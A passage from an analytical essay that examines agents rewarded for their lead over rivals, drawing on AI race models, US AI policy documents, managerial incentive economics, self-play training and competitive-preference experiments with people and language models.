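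Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and that all the teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth

s × 1 − s × (1 − e) = se.

But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

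s = µ/(en),

or full safety if that number is above 1. Once teams have started to cut corners, doubling their enmity halves their safety.

This table shows the result for two teams when µ = 1.

| Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% |

The last row goes beyond the original paper, in which Armstrong and colleagues consider enmities only up to 1. They note that a team with an enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

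A lead-seeking team has exactly that preference. If it succeeds, it receives 1 and its rival receives 1 − e, so its lead is e. If the rival succeeds, its lead is −e, and if there is a disaster, its lead is 0. Dividing these leads by e gives scores of 1, −1 and 0 without changing the team's choices. The paper values a rival's success at 1 − e, so a score of −1 corresponds to an enmity of 2.

The difference objective therefore produces an enmity of 2 however closely the teams' interests were aligned, as long as each team does at least slightly better by winning. Suppose a team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0.99 if its rival does. The original enmity is 0.01, so two self-interested teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. Scoring the same teams by their leads raises that chance to 75%.

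Lead-seeking teams still take some precautions in this model, because a disaster would erase the lead they would gain by winning. They take fewer than any team in the paper's range would, because a disaster would also prevent a rival's success.

Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the risk, and they suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster also rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. With two teams, it rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

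### Races between players who fear catastrophe

In a newer model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how many restrictions to place on a technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves the player's chance of winning a prize. But the least restricted version sets the risk for everyone. The more powerful that version is, the more likely a catastrophe becomes, in which every player loses 1 point.

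A player who is more cautious than a rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players are equally reckless in any equilibrium where none of them randomises. The player who values the prize most determines how safe that equilibrium can be. Provided that nobody values the prize more than avoiding the catastrophe, the danger is greatest with two rivals, because a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are more.

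In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is worth only 0.1 points and the risk rises in proportion to recklessness. If recklessness has a moderate effect on who wins, two players accept a catastrophe risk of about 7% in the safest equilibrium. If the effect is ten times as strong, they accept about 42%. With five players, the risks are about 4% and 32%.

Two lead-seeking agents in this model would drop every restriction. In a catastrophe, both agents lose 1 point, so the lead doesn't change. If they are equally reckless, their expected lead is zero whatever the risk. If one becomes slightly more reckless, it has a better chance of winning the prize, so its expected lead is positive unless a catastrophe is certain.

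Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race can make even self-interested players ignore a shared catastrophe. Each player compares deploying a dangerous AI first with letting its rival do so. Suppose a working AI is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000. Going first has an expected payoff of

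0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1000 = -192,

and going second has an expected payoff of -200. The expected loss of 200 is in both figures, so it cancels out and each player tries to go first. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same risk. If both players would hold back as long as the other did, each would compare -192 with zero, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. In the example above, a lead-seeker would break such an agreement, because deploying while its rival held back would raise its expected lead from zero to 8.

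Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a shared danger can restrain profit-seeking firms. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. It also rises when both advance equally. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

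If the risk is low, the firms always race in equilibrium. If it is high, they don't race forever, and they can sustain an arrangement in which tied firms pause at the limit of what is safe. At intermediate risks, both racing and restraint are possible. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

A higher risk wouldn't restrain two lead-seeking firms in this way. Firms that stay level always have a lead of zero, whether they proceed safely or race until disaster strikes. Either firm would gain by pulling ahead while its rival stayed paused, because it would lead until the disaster and be level afterwards. A lead-seeking firm already ahead might slow down to protect its lead, but the firm behind it would welcome a disaster that erased the gap.

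These models derive behaviour from assumed payoffs and don't measure what real developers want. They do show that racing isn't good evidence of lead-seeking. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacles to restraint into players' impatience, the risk each player imposes on the others, and the contest between them. An agent could race for any of these reasons without valuing a lead for its own sake.

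### What American policy documents ask for

American officials have written about racing and leading in several policy texts, which can be read in different ways. Most concern a lead in technology or military strength. Wanting a lead in computer chips isn't the same as wanting a lead in payoffs, because a country could increase its lead in chips while its people and its rival's people both became worse off.

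The wording closest to the difference objective comes from a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. He said that in certain technologies, such as advanced chips, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He contrasted this with an older policy of staying "only a couple of generations ahead", which is close to a never-behind rule with a safety margin. He also said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries", and noted that Russia had resorted to chips from dishwashers in its military equipment.

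Taken alone, the sentence about chips is an instruction to maximise a lead. But Sullivan introduced these technologies as sources of progress in medicine, food security and clean energy, and he called the move to clean energy necessary for the health of the planet. That makes the lead a means to other things. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the policy as "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it didn't turn into conflict. An agent that cared only about its lead would want to avoid a conflict only if it expected to lose more than its rival, but Sullivan set no such condition.

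The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its introduction describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and gives "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people" as reasons to win it. This supports reading the lead as a means to doing well. In his preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. That wording is closer to a never-behind rule with a very wide margin, since the goal is a position that nobody can challenge, not the largest possible gap.

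The plan also tells agencies to compare American military and intelligence use of AI with that of rivals. An agent would need such comparisons under any of the three readings, either to increase its lead or to find out whether it was in danger. Other parts of the plan concern gains that the United States would share. In CNAS's annotated version of the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between calling for "dominance" and wanting allies to build on American technology. This tension doesn't settle which reading is right, because sharing technology with allies can increase a lead over an adversary.

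The Department of War (2026), the renamed US Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a January memo. One of its projects uses simulations to "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". The memo calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (The memo doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means getting a system to pursue what people intend.)

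This is the strongest support for the never-behind reading in these texts, because it ranks the danger of being slow above another danger. But a self-interested agent could reach the same judgement by weighing the two risks, and the word "outweigh" suggests such a comparison. An agent following an absolute rule against falling behind wouldn't need to know how large the other risk was. The memo also quotes an executive order that seeks AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing", competitiveness and security, which again treats the lead as a means to other ends.

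The Department of War's targets are less competitive than its language, because they don't subtract an adversary's results from its own. It wants suppliers to make new AI models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, and it plans to judge projects by their speed, use and effect on missions. These targets also don't measure human flourishing, so an agent that received only the targets couldn't know what purpose the lead was meant to serve.

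Later statements are similarly mixed. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work so that America continues to lead the world in the technology. That goal fits a never-behind rule, since it doesn't mention the size of the lead. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at a summit in November Trump boasted of American leadership but also praised AI for bringing prosperity to "people all around the globe". A lead-seeker would have no reason to welcome a rival's share of that prosperity.

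A government with a pure difference objective would prefer (-50, -120) to (100, 90), and none of these texts expresses that preference. They are less clear about whether the United States should accept (-50, -120) to avoid (150, 160), as a never-behind agent would but a self-interested one would not. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China. An agent ordered to stay ahead would need that definition to specify which of these two outcomes to choose.

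## Why would anyone give an agent this objective?

A company or government that only wants a high payoff for itself can still have good reasons to reward an agent for its lead over a rival. The rival may give way if it knows the agent is seeking a lead, and comparing the agent's results with the rival's can show how well the agent is doing its job. Engineers who train programs to win games need a reward that only one side can earn at a time. A country that falls behind a rival may later be unable to defend itself.

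### A manager who won't back down

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output:

price = 12 − q1 − q2.

A profit-seeking manager whose rival produces q2 does best by producing (12 − q2)/2. Two such managers produce 4 each, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose the first firm's owner hires a lead-seeking manager instead. The first firm's lead is

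(q1 − q2)(12 − q1 − q2) = (12q1 − q1²) − (12q2 − q2²).

The manager controls only the first bracket, which is largest when q1 is 6, so the manager produces 6 whatever the rival does. A profit-seeking rival's best response is to produce 3. The price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The owner, who wants profit, makes 2 more by hiring a manager with a different objective.

Miller and Pazgal (2002) give this example in smaller units in *Relative Performance as a Strategic Commitment Mechanism*. They point out that the first firm gets its best possible payoff, the same as if it chose its output first and the rival then adjusted.

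A profit-seeking manager can't get this result by announcing an output of 6. If the rival believed the announcement and produced 3, the manager would do better to cut output to 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the announcement. A lead-seeking manager has no reason to make that cut, because it would reduce the lead from 9 to 6.75.

The owner could also sign a contract that fixes output at 6, but then the firm couldn't adapt to circumstances as it could with an objective. If demand is stronger than expected and the price is 20 minus total output, a lead-seeker produces 10 and earns 50, while a firm stuck at 6 earns 42. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, likewise argue that owners who are unsure about the market want managers who can respond to it. In their model, owners care only about profit but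 reward managers for a mixture of profits and sales, rather than for a lead.

### The owners' game of chicken

The other owner can hire a lead-seeker too. Two lead-seekers produce 6 each, the price falls to zero, and neither firm earns anything. The owners therefore face this game when they choose their managers:

| | Owner II hires a profit-seeker | Owner II hires a lead-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Owner I hires a profit-seeker | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
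| Owner I hires a lead-seeker | 18, 9 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, in which hiring a lead-seeker is like driving straight ahead. An owner does better with a lead-seeker if the other owner has a profit-seeker (18 instead of 16), but better with a profit-seeker if the other has a lead-seeker (9 instead of 0). The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither owner randomizes, and in each, one owner hires a lead-seeker and the other hires a profit-seeker.

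In another equilibrium, each owner hires a lead-seeker with probability 2/11, or about 18%. Each then earns about 14.7 on average, less than the 16 they would earn if lead-seeking managers didn't exist. About 3% of the time, both hire lead-seekers and earn nothing.

An owner benefits from hiring first. In a version of the model with production costs, Miller and Pazgal find that if those costs are low enough, the first owner to hire chooses a pure lead-seeker and the other chooses a profit-seeker. If the owners hire at the same time and can choose managers who put only some weight on the rival's profit, each owner earns 13.5 in our units in the symmetric equilibrium, which is still less than each would earn if both hired ordinary profit-seekers.

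The owners would regret a price war, but managers rewarded for their lead over the rival wouldn't, because that lead is zero whether the firms earn 16 each or nothing. An owner who uses a lead-seeking agent to win at chicken is relying on the other owner to swerve, because the agent never will.

Customers, though, benefit greatly from the price war, since they get 12 units for free. Miller and Pazgal describe a 1996 proposal by Lundgren for governments to exploit this by setting the weight firms put on their rivals' profits. With the right weight, the firms are in a zero-sum game and can't gain by colluding. So someone who benefits from a contest can have a good reason to give both contestants the difference objective, provided the contest harms only the contestants.

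### The rival has to know

The lead-seeking manager helps the owner only by changing what the rival does. If the rival doesn't know about the new manager, it goes on producing 4. The lead-seeker produces 6, the price is 2, and the owner's firm earns 12 while the rival earns 8. The owner loses 4 points of profit and gains only a lead, which the owner never wanted.

Fershtman and Judd note that owners therefore want rivals to know their managers' incentives. They suggest that managers who compete for long enough would learn one another's incentives from experience.

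But an owner could hire a lead-seeker in public and then privately offer a bonus for profit. If the rival believed the public contract and produced 3, the manager would produce 4.5 and the owner would earn 20.25. A rival who suspects such a bonus has no reason to produce only 3. Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that contracts rivals can't observe don't work as commitments if everyone knows both that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent and that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. They can work in other conditions.

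Miller and Pazgal solve this by relying on the manager's personality instead of the contract. An owner can change a bonus scheme overnight, but a manager known throughout the industry for hating to lose will probably still hate losing next year. For the same reason, the owner can't easily call off a price war that is going badly.

### When it pays to be friendly

The advantage also depends on how the rival responds to aggression. In the example above, when one firm produces more, a profit-seeking rival produces less. But if the firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices, a price cut by one leads the other to cut too. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then want managers who keep prices high, hoping rivals will follow.

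Suppose each firm's sales are 12 minus its own price plus half of its rival's price.

| Managers | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Two profit-seekers | 8, 8 | 64, 64 |
| One lead-seeker, one profit-seeker | 6, 7.5 | 58.5, 56.25 |
| Two lead-seekers | 6, 6 | 54, 54 |
| Two managers who value a dollar of the rival's profit at a third of a dollar of their own | 9, 9 | 67.5, 67.5 |

An owner who can choose only between a profit-seeker and a lead-seeker now does better hiring a profit-seeker, whichever the other owner hires. If the owners have a wider choice, Miller and Pazgal's formula gives the last row, where each manager is slightly generous to the other firm. Satoh and Tanaka (2016), in *Two person zero-sum game with two sets of strategic variables*, show that two lead-seeking firms reach the same outcome whether they set prices or outputs. Here they would earn 54 each either way, while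 two profit-seekers who set outputs would earn about 69 each.

In the second row of the table, the lead-seeker earns more than its rival but less than the 64 it would have earned as a profit-seeker, so we should be careful about claims that lead-seekers win. *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1999) identifies many games in which players who care about relative as well as absolute payoffs earn more in absolute terms than players who care only about absolute payoffs. These include competition over outputs, competition over prices and some arms races. But the paper's theorems compare players within the same game, while an owner deciding whom to hire needs to compare two games, one with a lead-seeker and one without.

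Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, do make that comparison. They find that in almost every game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, a player can gain by having preferences that differ at least slightly from its real payoff. This is because a small bias has almost no direct effect on the player's payoff but a much larger effect through the rival's response. In the duopoly where each firm produces 4, if one manager is slightly too aggressive and produces 4.1, the firm directly loses only 0.01, because profit is almost flat near its highest point. But a rival who knows this cuts output to 3.95, which raises the aggressive firm's profit by about 0.2.

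Heifetz and colleagues stress that the best bias could be spite or altruism, depending on the game, so it isn't always a desire for a lead. In the pricing example it was altruism. Their main results also assume that players can see each other's preferences perfectly, although they give an example in which an imperfect view is enough. Miller and Pazgal find that as more firms compete on output, the weight that owners want their managers to put on rivals' profits shrinks towards zero.

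We might still expect lead-seekers to spread if they often earn more than others. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya study this in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), using a model that matches players at random. A stable outcome there has to be efficient if players can see each other's preferences, and a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs if they can't. The duopoly outcome in which two lead-seekers earn nothing meets neither condition, so it isn't stable.

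DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that models of this kind usually restrict agents artificially by assuming they always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. This restriction also matters for the argument about commitment, because an agent that could visibly bind itself to the right output in every market condition would earn the same 18 points as the lead-seeker without wanting a lead. Its owner could also tell it in advance to stop if both firms were heading for ruin.

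### Separating skill from luck

The argument from measurement holds even if the rival doesn't back down. An employer often sees an agent's results but not its effort, and the results depend partly on luck. If the same luck affects somebody else, the employer can use that person's results to correct for it.

Suppose two managers sell umbrellas in neighbouring towns, and each one's sales are the sum of three things:

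sales = effort + shared luck + own luck.

The weather affects both managers' sales, so subtracting one manager's sales from the other's cancels it out. What remains is the difference in their effort and in their individual luck, such as a broken-down van. An extra unit of effort still raises a manager's lead by one, so the incentive to work is as strong as before. Koçkesen and colleagues credit the economist Bengt Holmström with the general point that owners who can't observe effort may benefit from basing pay on relative as well as absolute profits when some uncertainty is common to the whole industry.

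The manager can benefit too, since the weather no longer affects the manager's pay. A manager who dislikes risk will accept a lower average salary in exchange for a steadier one. Miller and Pazgal cite a 1992 model by Fumas in which owners save money this way.

Whether the comparison is more accurate depends on how much of the luck is shared. This table measures luck by its standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

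| Shared luck | Each manager's own luck | Noise in one manager's sales | Noise in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 31.6 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.2 | 14.1 |

If shared luck is large, the comparison cuts the noise by more than half. If it is small, the comparison makes things worse, because it adds the other manager's luck to the score. (Subtracting only part of the other manager's sales would reduce the noise further in every row.)

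Such comparisons are common in business. *Organizational design* (2010) reports that firms often reward managers for their performance relative to competitors, and that outside benchmarks for executive pay are well documented. It counts market share targets as a form of competitor orientation, because a firm's share depends on other firms' sales as well as its own. Much like a lead over a rival, market share can fail to show a loss that every firm suffers. If every firm in an industry loses half of its customers, no firm's share changes.

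The case for subtracting shared gains and losses assumes that they come from luck. Nobody can change the weather, so taking it out of the score removes no useful incentive. But suppose the umbrellas have a dangerous fault, and either manager could have them all repaired for 1 point. If neither does, each loses 50 points in sales once the news gets out. Arranging the repair would gain a manager 49 points if their pay depends on sales and costs, but lose them 1 point if it depends on their lead. Subtracting shared losses cancels out the scandal just as it cancels out a spell of dry weather, so someone who sees only the managers' leads can't tell that either has happened.

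A manager may also be able to affect the other manager's results. Under the difference objective, preventing ten of the other manager's sales is worth as much as making ten more. The executives described earlier exploited a comparison in another way. They moved their firms' money into industry-wide investments, which steadied their pay by making their own results more like their rivals'.

Employers can choose reward schemes that give agents shared interests instead of opposed ones. *Contracts with interdependent preferences* builds on a 1981 model by Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen. It compares tournaments, where an agent's reward tends to fall when the others' rewards rise, with joint liability, where rewards rise and fall together. It finds that when agents care about one another's payoffs, the best contract leans towards joint liability, especially in larger teams.

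An employer can also use a comparison as evidence without making it the agent's goal. If the neighbouring town's sales fell by half, the employer has a good reason not to blame a manager for a bad year, but can still hold the manager responsible for the faulty umbrellas.

### Training programs to win

In games with one winner, the difference objective can be the same as the real goal. The two sides' chances of winning always add up to 1, so, as in any constant-sum game, a program that maximises its lead also maximises its own chance. The objective's indifference to shared ruin doesn't matter here, because the rules always produce one winner and one loser.

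OpenAI's 2019 *Dota 2* program is an example. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the engineers wanted to maximise the chance of beating professional players, but found that the program also needed the smaller rewards described earlier, such as those for gold. They subtracted the enemy team's rewards as one of several ways to exploit the game's zero-sum structure.

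The program learned mainly through self-play, competing against copies of itself. It faced its latest version in 80% of its games and older versions in the rest. The subtraction stops two copies from both scoring well by collecting gold peacefully and putting off the fight, which they could do if each were simply rewarded for gold.

Self-play also gives an agent an opponent of about its own strength at every stage. An agent would learn little from matches it always won or always lost.

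The drawback is that the score no longer measures progress, because two identical copies have an average lead of zero however well they play. OpenAI's engineers therefore had to test the program against other opponents, starting with amateurs, then professionals and finally the world champions, whom it beat 2–0 in April 2019. Later that month it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

This way of training suits a task only if the task is really a contest. Suppose engineers used it to train routing programs for two delivery companies that share the same roads. The programs would learn to get parcels delivered faster than the other company, but a traffic jam that delayed both fleets equally would cost them nothing. Neither would learn to avoid such jams, even though both companies and all their customers would want it to. (Whether a program that learned to seek a lead in a game goes on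 seeking one elsewhere is a separate question.)

### A lead today and welfare tomorrow

Realist scholars of international relations, such as Kenneth Waltz, argue that states have to worry about relative gains because no higher authority protects them. A neighbour that grows faster may one day use its extra wealth to buy an army. On this view, even a state that cares only about its own people has to watch its lead over rivals.

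To see how far this argument goes, suppose each point of lead today is worth v points of welfare to a state tomorrow, because it makes the state safer or improves its bargaining position. If today's payoffs are a for the state and b for its rival, the state's total is

a + v(a − b).

The earlier trade gives a state 10 points and its rival 12. The state's lead falls by 2, so the trade is worth 10 − 2v to it. It accepts if v is below 5 and refuses if v is above 5, so a refusal that looks like spite can come from a reasonable fear of the future. If two countries don't expect to fight or threaten each other, v may be close to zero, and then the state has no reason to refuse.

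The state still isn't a lead-seeker, however large v is. If v is below 500, the state would accept a trade worth 1,000 to itself and 1,002 to its rival. A lead-seeker would refuse any trade that gained its rival more than itself. If both sides lose 50 points, the state's total falls by 50, while a lead-seeker's score doesn't change.

A leader might decide that the future matters so much more than the present that the first term isn't worth including, and tell an agent to maximise the lead alone. The lead is then a proxy, something we measure or pursue in place of what we really want. It may be a good proxy for ordinary decisions about trade or defence spending, but a lead is useful in the future only if the side that holds it survives.

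Suppose a state's future is worth 100 points if it stays level with its rival, plus 5 for each point it leads by. It can race for a 10-point lead, which would raise that value to 150, but the race may end in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Expected future payoff | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay level | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Race | 20% | 120 | 8 |
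| Race | 50% | 75 | 5 |
| Race | 90% | 15 | 1 |

The state should race if the chance of catastrophe is below a third and stay level if it is higher. A lead-seeking agent races in every case, as it did in the earlier gamble. The proxy therefore leads to the same choice as the goal when the risk is 20%, but to the wrong choice when the risk is above a third.

The state's own limit also depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks the rival will otherwise get 10 points ahead without endangering either side, its future without racing is worth only 50, and it should accept a risk of up to two-thirds. So fear of falling behind can justify very large risks even for a state that cares only about its own welfare. But such a state would change its mind if the rival agreed to stay level, whereas a lead-seeking agent wouldn't.

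## Do people and AI systems put the lead before their own payoff?

A state that turns down a trade because its rival would gain more may only fear a future war, so its refusal doesn't show whether it values a lead for its own sake. To find out, we need a choice in which getting ahead lowers the chooser's own payoff and brings no later advantage. Psychologists began offering people such choices around 1960.

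### Experiments with people

Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues ran some of the earliest of these experiments, which *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits. One of them, Game H4, is the farmers' game with one number changed:

| | Player II cooperates | Player II defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player I cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Player I defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player who wants a high payoff does best to cooperate, and one who wants a lead does best to defect. At least one player defected in 72% of plays. If both players were equally likely to defect and chose independently, each defected about 47% of the time. Minas and colleagues concluded that their subjects' behaviour came "in good part" from trying to maximise the difference between their own payoff and the other player's.

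But the players who defected may also have cared about their own payoff. Suppose a player maximises its own payoff minus k times the other's. Then k = 0 is pure self-interest and k = 1 is the difference objective. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 4 − 4k and defecting scores 3 − k, so defecting is better if k is above 1/3. The same is true against a defector. A player with k = 0.4 would therefore always defect, but would still value (100, 100) at 60 and (-100, -100) at -60.

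Some players may have been trying not to fall behind. The 2026 essay models a player who loses α points of satisfaction for each point they are behind and gains nothing from being ahead. If α is 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4 and defecting is worth 3, but against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and defecting is worth 0. The player therefore cooperates if the other is likely to cooperate and defects if the other is more likely than not to defect, so two suspicious players could end up at (0, 0) even though neither wanted to win.

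Other subjects may have misunderstood the payoffs. The essay notes that early laboratories didn't routinely check for this, but argues that the pattern was too systematic to be mere error.

McClintock and McNeel (1966), in *Reward level and game playing behavior*, used a starker game, the Maximizing Difference Game. Both players get 6 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Someone who defects against a cooperator gives up 1 point to make the other lose 6, and the only reason to do so is to beat the other player. The game detects rivalry well but is a poor measure of its strength, since any k above 1/6 is enough to make a player defect against a cooperator.

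Cooperation also depends on what the points are worth. *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy* cites an experiment by Gallo in which pairs playing for money cooperated more than pairs playing for imaginary points. In one of the paper's own groups, people playing for points cooperated significantly more when their partners were earning money. When points buy nothing, players may have little to aim for except outscoring the other player.

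Messick and McClintock (1968) found no significant difference in how much players competed between those who saw only their own running total and those who also saw the other player's, at least in the game they used.

### When only one person chooses

Nobody has to fear being exploited if only one person has a choice. In a money-burning game, a player can pay to destroy some of another person's money. The economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald reported in 2001 that most of their players did so.

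*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes a newer version, in which each token a participant spends takes 5 tokens from someone else's bonus. The participant starts with 40 tokens and the other person's bonus is 100, so spending 20 tokens eliminates the bonus. A self-interested participant spends nothing, while a lead-seeker spends 20 tokens to turn a deficit of 60 into a lead of 20.

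The people whose money could be burned had done a task in which they could look up a chatbot's answer. The researchers designed the game so that the main reason to burn someone's money would be that the person hadn't deserved it. A player with that motive disapproves of how the other person earned the money and may not care who ends up with more. Wanting to end up ahead leads to the same payment, so the number of tokens paid doesn't show which motive a player had.

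Psychologists also use a test called Social Value Orientation, which *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) sets out. The subject makes six choices, each among nine ways of dividing points with another person. The test then turns the averages into an angle:

angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)).

Someone who averages 95 points for themselves and 50 for the other person has an angle of 0° and counts as an individualist. Someone who averages 85 and 40 has an angle of about -16°, which is below the cut-off of -12.04°, and counts as competitive.

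A competitive score shows that someone will give up some of their own payoff for a lead, but only when the sacrifice is small, because the test offers no larger ones. The same is true of Game H4, where a 2-point lead requires giving up 1 point. A true lead-seeker would give up any amount. Such people are probably uncommon, since Macé and colleagues conclude from the literature that a general wish to impose large losses on others, whatever they have done, is rare in humans, though they find the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing everywhere.

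### Models that were told to compete

Researchers have given similar games to large language models. A model could compete because someone told it to, make competitive choices without being asked, or have a consistent preference for being ahead across different settings. Each of these needs its own evidence, and the easiest to get is evidence that a model competes when told to.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two models from 2024 to write strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They asked for 25 each of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. This table gives the average payoffs per round for the simplest version of the instructions, with the first-named strategy's payoff first.

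| Pairing | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09, 1.55 | 1.42, 1.41 |
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81, 1.81 | 1.56, 1.56 |
| Neutral against neutral | 2.99, 2.99 | 2.98, 2.98 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.99, 2.99 |

Over a whole match, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies finished about 540 points ahead of its cooperative ones, but they earned about 910 fewer points than a cooperative strategy earns against another cooperative strategy. Claude's aggressive strategies gave up even more points and gained almost no lead.

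The neutral strategies did about as well together as the cooperative ones, so the difference came from the instruction to be aggressive. Unlike ChatGPT-4o's strategies, Claude's often compared their running total with the opponent's. This doesn't necessarily show rivalry, because a player who only wants points can also use the comparison to notice that an opponent is exploiting them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the copies told to deceive used feints. These copies also tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't score much better than those opponents.

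A model can also accept a deficit when its instructions point that way. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. An agent that bids x against y earns

2x/(x + y) − x.

When told to maximise their profit in the current round, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium, where both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. The researchers then asked them to maximise their total over ten rounds and hinted that both would gain if both bid less. In one match, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first agent then earned about 0.57, while the second earned about 1.13 if the resource was worth as much to it. The first agent kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that it was still earning more than before. An agent seeking a lead would have raised its bid. But the instructions had recommended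 low bids, so the agent may also have been following them.

The most direct comparison would be to tell some copies of a model to beat the opponent and others to score as many points as possible, but none of these three experiments did this. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), which puts models in charge of simulated fishing communities, contains wording close to this. It describes a "competitive" person, who wants good results and also wants others to do badly, and an "individualistic" one, who cares only about their own results. The competitive person still differs from a lead-seeker, who would be satisfied with a bad result if the others did worse.

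### Competitive choices nobody asked for

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) came close to directly testing whether eight models are indifferent to equal losses. Each model chose among four ways of giving points to itself and another model. They then told it that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Then they told it what the other model had supposedly chosen and let it change again. They ran 896 of these conversations for each of three payoff tables.

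| Option | "Constant gap" | Lead | "Increasing gap" | Lead | "Decreasing gap" | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | -2 | 5, 7 | -2 | 5, 9 | -4 |
| B | 4, 2 | 2 | 4, 1 | 3 | 4, 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, -1 | 2 | 2, -2 | 4 | 1, -2 | 3 |
| D | -3, -5 | 2 | -1, -6 | 5 | -3, -4 | 1 |

These numbers come from the paper's appendix, and they don't match the descriptions in its main text. In the first table, option A leaves the model 2 points behind, though the main text describes the gap as constant. In the second, the model's lead rises as its own points fall, though the main text says they rise together. In the third, option B gives the model both more points and a larger lead than option D, though the main text says gaining points always shrinks the lead.

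The appendix is probably right about what the models saw. The paper reports three scores for models that always chose B from the first table, and we can reproduce all three from the appendix. For example, one score is the share of the available points that a model gives up, which is (5 − 4)/(5 − (−3)) = 0.125, as reported. (The paper calls this score "self-first" and treats it as a measure of self-interest, although it is zero for a model that takes as many points as it can.)

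The three kinds of agent described earlier would choose differently:

| Agent | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | A | A | A |
| Never-behind | B | B | B |
| Lead-seeker | B, C or D | D | B or C |

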